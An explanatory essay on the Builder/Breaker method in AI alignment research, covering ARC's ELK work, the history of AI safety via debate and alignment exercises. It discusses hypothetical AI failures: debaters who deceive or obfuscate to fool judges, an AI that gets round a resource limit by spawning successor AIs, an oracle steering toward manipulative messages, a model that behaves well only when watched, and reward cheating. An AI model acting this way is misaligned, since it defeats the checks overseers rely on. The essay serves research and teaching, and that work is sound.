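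Demski uses quantilizers to show how useful a good definition can be. People often worry that an AI will optimise too hard for an imperfect goal. With a quantilizer, the Builder can say exactly how hard is too hard, because the guarantee weakens by a known amount as q shrinks. Wentworth more ambitiously wants to find "true names", concepts that hold up however hard an AI optimises. Demski doesn't think this aim is wrong, but says it sounds like magic and would exclude the quantilizer, whose guarantee breaks down under enough optimisation.

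Definitions become more important as the game moves from what Demski calls the early game to the late game. Early arguments need no mathematics. The Builder might say that an AI should act like a good human trader on a good day, and the Breaker might answer that some very successful traders are reckless. In the late game, the Builder claims that the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and the Breaker asks whether a cost can be negative.

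Demski thinks this progression can unite Christiano's way of working with MIRI's, though he warns against taking it as a description of the real Christiano or MIRI. He also applies the idea to *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a MIRI dialogue in which people who don't yet understand how rockets move have to justify their theoretical work to a sceptic named Alfonso. According to Demski, most of Alfonso's mistakes come from not understanding the Builder/Breaker game.

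Playing the game seems a good way to choose concepts to study, but players can often make a lot of progress without defining those concepts. ARC played all its ELK rounds without a definition of knowledge, by using only cases where the AI plainly knew better than it reported. Players need to define a term only if the verdict depends on a borderline case.

### Starting with the whole problem

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski recommends playing on the whole alignment problem, at least for a while, before choosing a sub-problem. The familiar sub-problems include giving an AI the right values, preventing it from gaming its reward, limiting its side effects, and making sure it adopts the goal it is trained on. But no specific plan fits all of them together, so someone who solves one can't be very confident that the solution will ever be useful.

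Stating each sub-problem carefully enough would fix this, but Demski thinks researchers are still too confused about the main concepts to do so. They have to state sub-problems informally, and an informal statement can have several formal versions. For example, to limit side effects, one plan might need an AI that changes as little as possible, while another might need one whose changes people can undo. A researcher who hasn't thought about the overall plan could solve the wrong version.

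A commenter on the post said he had the sense that nobody had ever split alignment into even two parts that people could work on separately. He contrasted this with the wider economy, where dividing work this way is a large part of what makes people effective.

ARC's work is a reason not to take this advice too far. ELK is a sub-problem, and its narrowness helped the Breaker produce exact counterexamples, while the outlines for alignment as a whole are mostly too vague to break. Demski agrees that the game also works on sub-problems. A few rounds on the whole problem may be enough if the researcher can then explain how a solution to the sub-problem would be used, as ARC could with ELK.

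### Two ways to finish

Christiano describes two ways for the work to succeed. The first is to find a precise algorithm with no plausible failure story, which researchers can then build and test. The second is to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. He hopes such an account would identify "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. ARC took a step towards such a case when it described to its contestants a world in which all of ARC's strategies failed at once.

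He said his 2021 odds for the first outcome, 25 to 50 per cent, came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and that it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. One of those intuitions came from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where he thinks people surprisingly often either solve a problem or see clearly why they can't. He also thought there might be a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. These views date from before the ELK contest and before ARC turned to formal explanations of neural networks. ARC hasn't reported reaching either outcome since.

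A commenter on his post compared his method to that of Nancy Lynch, who studies how separate computers can coordinate by sending messages. Lynch describes switching between looking for an algorithm for a task and trying to prove that none exists, whenever she and her colleagues got stuck. Her intuitions about which would succeed had been wrong about half the time. Switching can help because the reason one algorithm fails may apply to all of them, and a gap in an impossibility proof may suggest an algorithm.

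In one case, Lynch and two colleagues studied how to send messages reliably over a channel that loses packets. They proved that this is impossible with a limited number of different packet labels, because the channel can hold back some packets and deliver them later, so that the receiver takes them for a new message. The proof relied on the technical assumption that the number of packets needed for each message stays below some fixed limit when everything goes well. They were trying to prove the result without this assumption when other researchers showed that it was necessary, by finding an algorithm that does the task but needs more and more packets for each new message.

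Lynch insists that an impossibility proof makes no sense without a precise statement of the problem. The task may be impossible for a trivial reason if the statement requires too much, or solvable by a trivial algorithm if it requires too little. This makes Christiano's second outcome hard to reach in full. Players can explain in plain English why every algorithm they have thought of fails, but they would have to be far into the late game to show that every possible algorithm fails.

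Christiano gives cryptography as an example of a field that moved from early stories to formal definitions. Its researchers talked loosely about "cheating" and "learning" before they had defined either formally. One definition they arrived at was semantic security, which means roughly that an eavesdropper can't feasibly work out anything from an encrypted message that they couldn't have worked out without it.

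But Christiano acknowledges that a theorist who describes a difficult network for an algorithm can, if asked, list every point and connection, while nobody can describe a real-world situation completely. He thinks this difference is usually one of degree, since theorists rarely need to write out the whole network. Another commenter found cryptography less reassuring, because its history had made him much more pessimistic about alignment.

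### Excluding the awkward case

Repeated play goes wrong if the players answer every counterexample by changing what their words mean. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, warned against this in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), an imaginary classroom discussion of one theorem. The theorem is that for any polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

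The teacher's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. A student then brings up a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so corners minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. Another student protests that the hollow cube isn't a real polyhedron and offers a definition that excludes it. He offers a new definition each time somebody finds another odd solid.

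Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". It can save the theorem from any counterexample, but the class learns nothing about why the theorem is true. He prefers to find the step of the proof that fails for the awkward case. The hollow cube can't be stretched flat after one face is removed, because its inner surface isn't attached to the outer one. Mathematicians can therefore make that step a condition of the theorem. The new theorem covers fewer solids, but the condition helps explain why it is true of them.

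A Builder who replies that a colluding supervisor was never "trustworthy" is monster-barring, which means redefining a term to exclude a counterexample. A Breaker can do it too, by deciding that whatever the Builder's AI does isn't real alignment. Christiano comes close to this when he adopts an assumption about the world and discards the failure stories that violate it, but he wants players to state the assumption so that others can still attack it.

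### Debate: the first rules

The history of AI debate shows how this works over several years. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original rules. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and training rewards only the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

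"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the advantages of each place. But if both debaters are good enough, each will have picked the strongest reply available, so the judge can learn a lot about all the other lines of argument from this one.

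A debate can also settle questions whose full answer is too long to check. Suppose a liar says that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater asks for the count in each half. The liar says five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20, and the honest debater disputes the five. Each challenge halves the range, until the liar has to claim that a single number, such as 9, is prime. The judge can check that 9 is 3 × 3. About 20 challenges would be enough for a million numbers.

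Irving and colleagues generalised this into a theorem. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

"AI safety via debate" also tests a very simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels chosen at random, it recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the judge recognised 48.2 per cent of the digits from random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2 per cent of the time.

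In these games the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When it didn't have to name one, the honest player won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. The experiment therefore supported requiring debaters to commit to an answer in advance. But neither player could lie about what a pixel looked like, a restriction that doesn't apply to people arguing in words.

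### What human debaters broke

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AIs (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). One expert defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong one. A typical puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

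They worked in a loop much like Builder/Breaker. When the debates went well, they tried harder questions and more devious arguments. When the debates failed, they tried to identify the problem, changed the rules to address it and started again.

At first the debaters could write whatever they liked, and this didn't work reliably even when very smart judges spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored difficult questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. The theory assumed that an honest debater could focus the debate on the flaw in a false argument, but the dishonest debater could often steer it away from the flaw.

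The team therefore had both debaters break their arguments into a few short claims and object to each other's claims. Each later round dealt with only one disputed objection from the round before, until the judge had a single narrow point to decide. The debaters wrote their arguments at the same time because the team had noticed that whoever chose how to approach the question had an advantage.

The new rules exposed a problem with ambiguous words. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills over only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increases, which it doesn't. The dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice if the honest debater disputed the increase in displacement, or the ice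 and air together if the honest debater disputed that the water would spill over. Explaining this ambiguity took more words than the rules allowed.

To fix this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no access to later arguments. The honest debater can ask it what "the iceberg" means. If it always gives the same answer, the honest debater knows which claim to attack, and if its answers vary, the debater can show the judge the contradiction.

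Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues used substitutes, such as going back to an earlier round when someone changed an answer. Cross-examination seemed to help in practice. They also report a proof that it extends the problems debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, which is at least as large.

Human trials exposed both the evasion and the ambiguity, although the ambiguity was partly foreseeable from the theory. The researchers already knew that debate couldn't handle every problem that involves more information than the judge can read. The trials showed how soon this limit causes problems, even with something as simple as an iceberg.

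### Arguments that nobody can check

Under the new rules, an argument counted as correct if the other debater couldn't show a flaw in it. This led to the most serious counterexample, which the team called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that neither side knows which step is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but can only say there must be a mistake somewhere.

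The team illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A mathematical test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater insists that it is prime, because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but might have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that a step in the proof that the test works must be wrong, without saying which one.

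Every step of the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has only a 10 per cent chance of finding the mistake.

The team didn't think the number example would be a problem in practice, since the honest debater could probably explain why one argument deserved more trust. They were more worried about the physics debates because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying.

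This counterexample came from theory, since Irving and others had thought of the general problem several years earlier. The human debates showed that people can produce it in ordinary language, on many questions.

As one fix, readers of the team's work suggested having the honest debater argue that the other side's argument looked obfuscated. But an expert may recognise a bad approach only because years of solving such problems make it feel messy, which the expert can't prove to a judge step by step. They also suggested having both debaters write out their whole arguments first. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out, and debate was meant to handle longer ones.

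The same problem affects iterated amplification, where people might divide a question into smaller ones that the assistants can't answer. Here the repeated failure revealed something about the underlying problem, since both methods depend on someone being able to find the bad step in a very long piece of reasoning. This difficulty didn't appear in the proofs about debate because they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

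### Repairs in theory

Later work made the amount of computation a debate requires part of the theorem, much as Lakatos recommends. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original framework might require the honest debater to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps, which for a problem of size 50 could mean 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. They designed rules under which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which for the same problem might be 50³, or 125,000. The honest debater can still win when the dishonest one uses exponentially many steps.

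Their rules also cover AIs that behave partly at random. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that their method for checking a simulation worked only if the simulation always gave the same result. Researchers found and fixed both the excessive computation and this restriction through theoretical analysis. But the new guarantee is most useful when the honest debater can carry out the reasoning that supports the answer. It doesn't obviously help an expert who can tell that a long argument is wrong but can't find the mistake.

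In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed that case with prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

The estimator can express doubt about a long argument without knowing where the mistake is. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that they are all correct is about 37 per cent. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which is hard for a dishonest prover who doesn't know where the mistake is.

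An honest prover could run into the same trouble with a long, correct argument. The guarantee therefore needs a stability assumption, roughly that tiny changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument that fails if each of 1,000 estimates drops by a tenth of a percentage point isn't stable. If the assumption holds, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the same year, relied on a forthcoming protocol with an assumption of this kind.

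This is a real repair because the assumption is explicit and the Breaker can attack it. The next step is to find out whether the questions people most need AIs to answer have stable arguments. If many don't, debate will be much less useful, even though the theorem is still true.

### Later tests and objections

Other work studies how well debate serves its human judges. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how much of the judge's time debate takes. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment with about half of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't, and could show the judge verified quotations from it. The researchers compared these debates with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

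This is a good way to find out whether a second voice helps. It is a weaker test of the weakness that obfuscated arguments exploit, because a quotation from a story can often settle a dispute directly, while a long technical argument may contain nothing that a judge could settle so easily.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues also worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. People tend to judge an argument partly by whether they already agree with its conclusion, so an AI that starts with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. They suggested using several judges, training them, or giving more weight to those who judge well, but said that experiments were needed to show whether people judge well enough.

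Researchers were still pursuing such objections in autumn 2026. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, challenges the hope that honesty is enough for debate to work. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) returns to the human judge. Its instructions to the AI debaters fix the evidence and conclusion of each turn, and a separate plan controls the style. If judges reach different verdicts on debates that differ only in style, the style must be the cause.

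## How to run the game as an exercise

A newcomer can play a version of the game in an hour or two with one other person and a shared document, though ARC's researchers and the people who worked on debate played their rounds over months or years. Langosco, Wentworth and Demski have each published instructions, and Nate Soares of MIRI has described a narrower game about what an AI does after training.

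### The missing feedback

Researchers can't get feedback by testing plans for an AGI that doesn't exist yet, so Langosco designed an exercise in which they get feedback from flaws in their own plans. In *An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk*, he grants that researchers pick up some judgement from deep learning and mathematics, but thinks they also need intuitions that those fields don't teach.

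The argument is weaker in 2026 than in 2023, because researchers now get some of this feedback. OpenAI learned from its agents' attack on Hugging Face that it couldn't rely on a sandbox alone, and Anthropic's researchers test remedies for deception on real models. A commenter on tsvibt's 2025 advice mentions another finding, that training a model on tasks where it can cheat makes it misaligned more generally, unless the training presents cheating as acceptable.

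But these results concern existing models. Another commenter knew of no theory at Anthropic that would justify extreme confidence that its techniques will work on future ones. tsvibt compares the field to ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon, and most current alignment research to drawing better sketches of it with the naked eye. That seems too harsh for experiments on how training shapes a model's habits, which can settle some disputes in the game. But these experiments can't yet show what an AI would do if it could defeat every check on it, which is the subject of many of the Breaker's stories.

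Players can also get feedback without an AI. In a six-week course in late 2022, John Wentworth had trainees choose an alignment strategy and look for its closest real-world counterpart. For AI debate, he suggested jury trials, and took their unreliability as a pretty bad sign for debate. Rohan, a trainee who describes the exercise in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, was inclined to agree about juries but wanted to hear the best case for debate first. Rohan also found that some proposals had no good counterpart.

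### Langosco's two phases

The player starts by writing a plausible story of how humanity avoids extinction or loss of control to AGI. A paragraph is enough, and the story can be about politics. An optimist might describe present trends continuing and explain how people would know that the AGI was behaving as they wanted. A pessimist would look for the most plausible way to change course, such as an agreement between companies not to build AGI. This builder phase ends when the player thinks the proposal has a decent chance of working, which for a pessimist means 5 to 10 per cent.

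Many people can't think of a proposal. Langosco suggests they write down what they expect to happen if somebody builds AGI. If the story ends badly, they can begin with the breaker phase and look for a way to fix the failure they described. They can also borrow an idea from an optimist or from a company's published plan.

In the breaker phase, the player picks the part of the proposal that seems weakest and fills in details, such as how the company trains the AI or what the government does. The details must be plausible, but they don't have to be a good forecast. A player who has to keep adjusting them to make the proposal work has probably found a flaw. The phase ends when the player is much more pessimistic about the proposal as written, though they may still like the general idea. Players who can't find a flaw should consider different kinds of failure, then ask other people to criticise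 the proposal. Langosco cites Schneier's law, a saying from computer security that anyone can design a system they can't break themselves.

The player then repairs the proposal and attacks it again. If it seems beyond repair, the player asks people who like similar ideas whether they can fix it. If they can't, the player starts again with a new one. Repairs make a proposal longer, and Langosco says it is probably time to scrap one that requires researchers to jump through "37 hoops". With that many conditions, small doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole proposal.

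Players judge a proposal only by their own understanding. They may know that cleverer people have thought about the problem for longer and disagree with them, but they set this aside during the exercise. Langosco also says that, judged this way, a proposal should seem more than 50 per cent likely to work, because players learn very little from finding a flaw in a plan they never believed in. This is hard to reconcile with the 5 to 10 per cent that he allows pessimists. Players could write down their estimate before and after each breaker phase, which would at least show whether they had changed their minds.

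The instructions don't include finding a proposal that works as a reason to stop. This is reasonable for practice, but someone who plays often may come to expect every plan to fail, which was part of Turner's complaint about the game.

### The oracle in three rounds

In Langosco's example, the Builder first proposes building an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions, instead of an agent that acts in the world. An oracle would be valuable, and the Builder argues that it would have no agency and therefore no reason to act against people.

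The Breaker asks what the company would do with the oracle. If a second company builds an AGI agent six months later, that agent could cause a catastrophe however careful the first company was. The Builder hasn't explained how an oracle would prevent this.

In the second round, the Builder proposes that the company train the oracle to answer questions such as whether a research programme will have catastrophic consequences, and whether talking to a particular person would persuade them to stop. The company can then use the oracle to find out when a rival is close to releasing a dangerous AGI, and to work out how to persuade the rival not to.

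Langosco isn't quite satisfied with the example, because the flaw in the original proposal is so obvious that the Breaker needs little detail to show it. He also doesn't break the second proposal. The third round below is not from his post.

The weakest part of the second proposal seems to be the persuasion. Suppose the company writes 1,000 different messages to the head of the rival lab, asks the oracle how likely each is to make the lab pause within a month, and sends the one with the highest probability. If one message in 200 contains a convincing lie, about five of the 1,000 do. A message chosen at random would probably be honest, but if lies persuade better than honest arguments, the company will send one of the five with a lie. The rival pauses, discovers the lie two months later, and ignores all further warnings, including a correct one about its own AGI. The company's search through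 the oracle's answers has much the same effect as a manipulative oracle would, even though the oracle never tried to manipulate anyone.

The Builder can limit the search by having people write a few honest messages for the oracle to compare. The Breaker then turns to the question about catastrophic consequences. No AI research programme has wiped out humanity, so whenever people know the answer to a question about human extinction, the answer is "no". An oracle that always answers "no" to such questions would get a perfect score on them in training.

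So the Builder proposes asking the oracle only about things people can observe within a year, such as whether a company's next model will pass a particular test of hacking ability. The answer turns out to be "yes" for some of these questions and "no" for others, so people can check how good the oracle is. Several companies train it together and agree in advance to pause if it predicts a dangerous result. The new proposal assumes that the companies will sign the agreement and keep to it, and that a model will show a dangerous ability on a test before it uses that ability to do harm.

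Most of the original problem is now in the agreement, and the oracle contributes fairly little. tsvibt advises beginners to play on full proposals because otherwise they won't learn about "shell games", presumably plans in which each part leaves the hard problem to another. Someone who worked only on the oracle could make it very accurate without noticing that the plan depends on the agreement.

### Demski's list of terms

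The exercise in Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* starts with a vague plan that has survived attempts to break it. The player lists the words in the plan that need defining.

For the oracle, the list would include "agency". A public prediction that a bank will fail can make the bank fail, and an oracle might learn to prefer such predictions because they come true more often. The player can ask whether that oracle would have agency. If the answer is that it would only if it chose the predictions for their effects, "chose" goes on the list too. Demski suggests doing the exercise before reading his examples, so that they don't influence the player's list.

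### Wentworth's Alignment Game Tree

In Wentworth's version, players cover many proposals at once, aiming for breadth over depth. In *MATS Models* (2022), he describes it as a game between humanity and nature, in which players write down strategies, how those strategies fail, how to patch them, and how the patches fail. His trainees played it in groups of two or three. One person listed as many proposals as possible in a shared document, and the others wrote flaws underneath. The first person could add patches below the flaws, and the others could attack those. A group that doesn't know where to start can list the best-known approaches and ask why each might not work.

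One document by trainees, *Alignment Game Tree*, includes a branch that runs roughly like this:

- Proposal: give the AI only five minutes and limited resources, so that it can't have much impact.
  - Flaw: it passes the task to another five-minute AI, which does the same, or to an AI with no limits.
    - Patch: forbid it to create successors, which requires a rigorous definition of "successor".
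    - Patch: run it in a closed environment where its computing power really is limited.
    - Patch: make it care about doing the task in five minutes, so that using other AIs lowers its score.
      - Flaw: defining "cares about doing it in five minutes" may be as hard as aligning the AI in the first place.

Other branches are much less detailed. One proposal consists of the words "Energy/effort penalty", and the only note below it is a question about how to put this into practice.

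The trainees returned to the game four weeks later, after reading the published arguments that most directly challenged their favourite strategies. This time they looked for "taut constraints", the failures that kept coming up across different proposals. Someone with £10 and three hours to cook for six people will probably run out of money before time. Money is the taut constraint, so a cheaper recipe would help and a quicker one wouldn't. Wentworth thinks researchers should likewise tackle the taut constraints in alignment directly.

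Five objections in the trainees' document begin with "How do we know", for example about whether an AI has learned human values or whether a smarter successor is still aligned. This suggests that checking what an AI has learned is a taut constraint, but people can ask "How do we know?" about any plan. Before counting such objections as repeats, a group should write down what specifically goes wrong in each case and check that it is the same problem.

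A commenter on *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* also recommends that researchers look for what their failed plans have in common. The commenter says researchers should be willing to become very abstract if the failures require it, but that becoming more abstract than that is a risky use of effort.

Wentworth designed the exercise because he thinks most newcomers waste years on dead ends and unimportant sub-problems. As evidence that it could help, he says that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant arrived at essentially the same sub-problem, ontology identification, by very different paths. He adds that Christiano reached it within months of adopting the builder/breaker method, after years on other approaches. This is suggestive, but the three may not have reached it independently, since they work in a small field where people read one another's work. Christiano also knew of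 the closely related translation problem well before he appreciated its importance, so the method may have helped him more to take the problem seriously than to find it.

The format is hard to use with large groups. When about 15 people wrote in one document, Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many of them complained that it was unmanageable. He suggests having some people act only as critics, or using sticky notes on a wall.

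### Soares's game about behaviour after training

Soares's game concerns whether an AI that behaves well in training will still behave well afterwards. It comes from a disagreement with Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it up in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. They imagined a language model about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 that predicts text well enough to predict what Alice, a talented alignment researcher, would do next. They then imagined training it for about ten more episodes to act exactly as she would. Both agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice should be safe. Soares was about 85 per cent confident that training an AI to do research as original as hers would, by default, produce something dangerous. Karnofsky thought this much less likely.

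Soares would play Breaker and describe something obviously dangerous the AI does once it is at work. Karnofsky would answer with a situation in the training data where an AI with that tendency would have made a mistake, and training would have corrected the tendency. Soares could then describe a subtler failure, or something else the AI might have learned that fits the data but isn't really like Alice.

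The Breaker wins if the Builder has to rely on exotic and unlikely training data. The Builder wins if the Breaker has to claim that the AI learned unnatural concepts, or if the AI could remove the wider danger from AI before the failure happens. In "hard mode", the Builder can use only data that people would plausibly produce without trying to prevent this problem. "Easy mode" also allows data that people create specifically to prevent it.

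A round could begin with a scenario in which the AI murders someone to pay for its research. The Builder replies that the training text is full of people who don't do this, so an AI that expected it of Alice would predict badly. The Breaker can answer, drawing on Karnofsky's summary of Soares's views, that even someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to achieve the goal. The AI could therefore have learned that Alice behaves well only when it suits her, and still predict her accurately. To rule this out, the Builder needs text in which Alice would gain from murder and nobody would find out, but she still refuses. Novels contain scenes like this, but the players might disagree about how much an AI would learn about Alice from them.

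Both players have to say what is in the training data, which makes their claims more concrete. But Soares concedes that the players invent all of it and that it's "hard to agree on who strained credulity more". He says his confidence comes from having played both sides. Karnofsky's write-up includes no complete game, and two readers asked to see some rounds. Until someone publishes full rounds, others can't judge whether Soares's confidence is justified.

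### What participants say

Rohan enjoyed Wentworth's course, but noted that playing the Game Tree quickly requires knowing many alignment proposals, and their strengths and weaknesses, from memory. He suggested that people who don't know them look them up as they play. An organiser who advertised a two-hour session of the same exercise thought it was a good way to improve one's understanding quickly, but gave a similar warning about people new to AI safety. Rohan's list of the exercises most worth repeating was mainly about mathematics and planning, and didn't include the Game Tree.

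Wentworth replied that many of the exercises probably needed more time. He had already written that he had no idea how often people should repeat his workshops or whether the skills last, though people reported getting a lot out of doing each one once.

An entrant in ARC's contest reviewed the ELK report and found it valuable mostly for showing the builder/breaker method in action. The reviewer would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk rather than reject each one over a single counterexample. The reviewer also conceded that the contest may have reduced independent thinking.

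These are testimonies, mostly from people who chose to take part. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study comparing people who play the game with similar people who spend the same time reading or doing experiments. Studies of appointed critics in other fields are only indirectly relevant. tsvibt advises playing far more often, but explicitly offers no evidence for this advice, which follows about ten years of work on the problem and some mentoring whose success is unknown.

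### Common faults and remedies

Vague proposals are hard to break, so the Breaker can ask for concrete examples. Wentworth gives one partner this job in other exercises, and says that almost nobody is annoying enough about it. If the Builder writes that "an unsupervised model learns human values", the Breaker can ask what data the model learns from and what it would output for a particular case, such as whether to lie to a dying patient.

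Breakers can be vague too, by saying that a superintelligent AI would find some way around any safeguard. A commenter on Langosco's post suggests asking first how a human would get around the safeguard. If that doesn't work, the Breaker can imagine a person who makes ten copies of themselves, thinks ten times as fast and writes code with superhuman accuracy. Under the five-minute limit in the trainees' document, this person would have the equivalent of 500 minutes of work. The Breaker then has to say what this person would do with that time, and the Builder can answer.

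Deference is harder to notice. tsvibt tells newcomers to assume they already defer to other people on many important questions, find out where, and gradually start to doubt. But asking a question like "What even is alignment?" can also be an easy way to avoid hearing what somebody in the field has learned. tsvibt recommends reading some of Yudkowsky's writing and little else, whereas Rohan found that players need to know existing proposals. To learn those proposals with less deference, newcomers could attack a proposal on their own before reading what others have said about it.

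Players also stop too soon. A single serious flaw may be fixable, so Langosco sends the player back to repair the proposal. tsvibt suggests breaking five proposals, doing something else for a while, and then inventing one or two more and breaking those along with some from the literature. When a proposal fails, tsvibt also suggests drawing a much wider conclusion, of the form "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then trying to refute it. For example, someone who has broken the oracle proposal might claim that no plan can work unless it stops every rival from building a dangerous AGI, and then look for a plan that leaves rivals free to build one and still ends well.

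## Evidence that appointed critics find real flaws

The closest thing to a measured version of Builder/Breaker comes from computer security. In 2015 and 2016, researchers led from the University of Maryland ran three programming contests in which teams built software, attacked one another's programs and then repaired their own. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes the first two contests, which had 116 teams. A longer paper with the same title (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) also covers the third, for a total of 156 teams.

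### Builders who break other people's work

Each phase of a contest lasted about two weeks. Teams in the first contest wrote a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system. In the second they wrote software for a cash machine and the bank it communicates with, and in the third a database that controls who can read what. Breakers could read the source code of every program that passed the basic tests. To claim a flaw, they had to submit a test that demonstrated it. For an ordinary bug, the organisers' software accepted the claim only if the challenged program failed the test and a reference program passed it.

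A security flaw earned four times as many points as an ordinary bug. Teams that found the same flaw split its points equally, so they had a reason to look for flaws that others would miss.

Of the 141 teams in the breaking phase, 115 had also built a qualifying program. Parker and colleagues estimate that these teams found about four more security flaws each than the other 26, after allowing for team size and the contest they entered. The estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 7.92. The builders' advantage in total breaking score, which also counted ordinary bugs, was not statistically significant.

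Building a program may teach people where similar programs go wrong. But 18 of the 26 other teams had tried to build one and failed to qualify, so the successful builders may instead have been better programmers. Parker and colleagues mention both explanations, and the contests can't separate them.

The result also doesn't show that people can break their own work, because the teams earned points by attacking other teams' programs. *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, a 2020 follow-up study, examined 94 programs from the contest. Teams had submitted 866 exploits against them, or about nine per program. Some exploits may have used the same flaw, but the builders still missed flaws even though they had experience in security and would have gained by finding them first.

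Michael Hicks, who conceived the contest, said the security industry often imagines "farming out" security checks to separate experts, according to *Paper on Build It, Break It, Fix It Competition*, an article from UMIACS, the university's computing institute. If building teaches people where to look for flaws, those experts should have built something similar themselves.

Contestants were often wrong about having found a flaw. Across the three contests they submitted 32,246 bug reports, and the automatic judge accepted 14,010, or 43 per cent. Many of the accepted reports were duplicates. Builders submitted 861 fixes, which dealt with 4,144 reports, or nearly five per fix. An alignment researcher who receives 20 objections to a proposal has no reference program for identifying the mistaken ones, and may find that the rest describe only two or three distinct problems.

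About a quarter of the breaking teams in the contests used automated tools to look for flaws, but this gave them no significant advantage. Parker and colleagues think this is because such tools find generic errors like crashes, while the security flaws mostly came from bad design or misused cryptography. A Breaker in alignment also has to reason about a design, but has no program to run and no specification that defines failure.

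Finding flaws is only useful if somebody then repairs the proposal. Many builders in the contests never fixed a bug, even though fixing bugs could win back points. In the third contest, the organisers also offered prizes to some lower-ranked teams, but this made no detectable difference.

### Pretended and sincere disagreement

A Breaker has to object whether or not they think the proposal will fail. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran an experiment to test whether it matters that a critic is only playing a part. She describes it in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

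Each participant had to decide how much compensation to award in a case. She read arguments that she thought came from three other people, but the researchers had written them all in advance. Two of these people agreed with her that the amount should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high amount. Some participants were told that this dissenter was giving his real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, but his arguments were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them, separating the participants' own ideas from repetitions of what others had said.

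Varol (2018), a popular account of this research, reports that only sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. Groups with an appointed devil's advocate showed about as much original thinking as groups with no dissenter. In one of Nemeth's comparisons, a devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people look for more support for their first opinion. She says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, whereas "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". She also says challenging a unanimous majority can free others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

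Varol goes too far in concluding that appointing a devil's advocate doesn't work, because other research has found benefits. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise say that past studies found devil's advocates improved on expert-based approaches that involve no conflict. They say the same of dialectical inquiry, in which somebody argues for a rival plan based on different assumptions.

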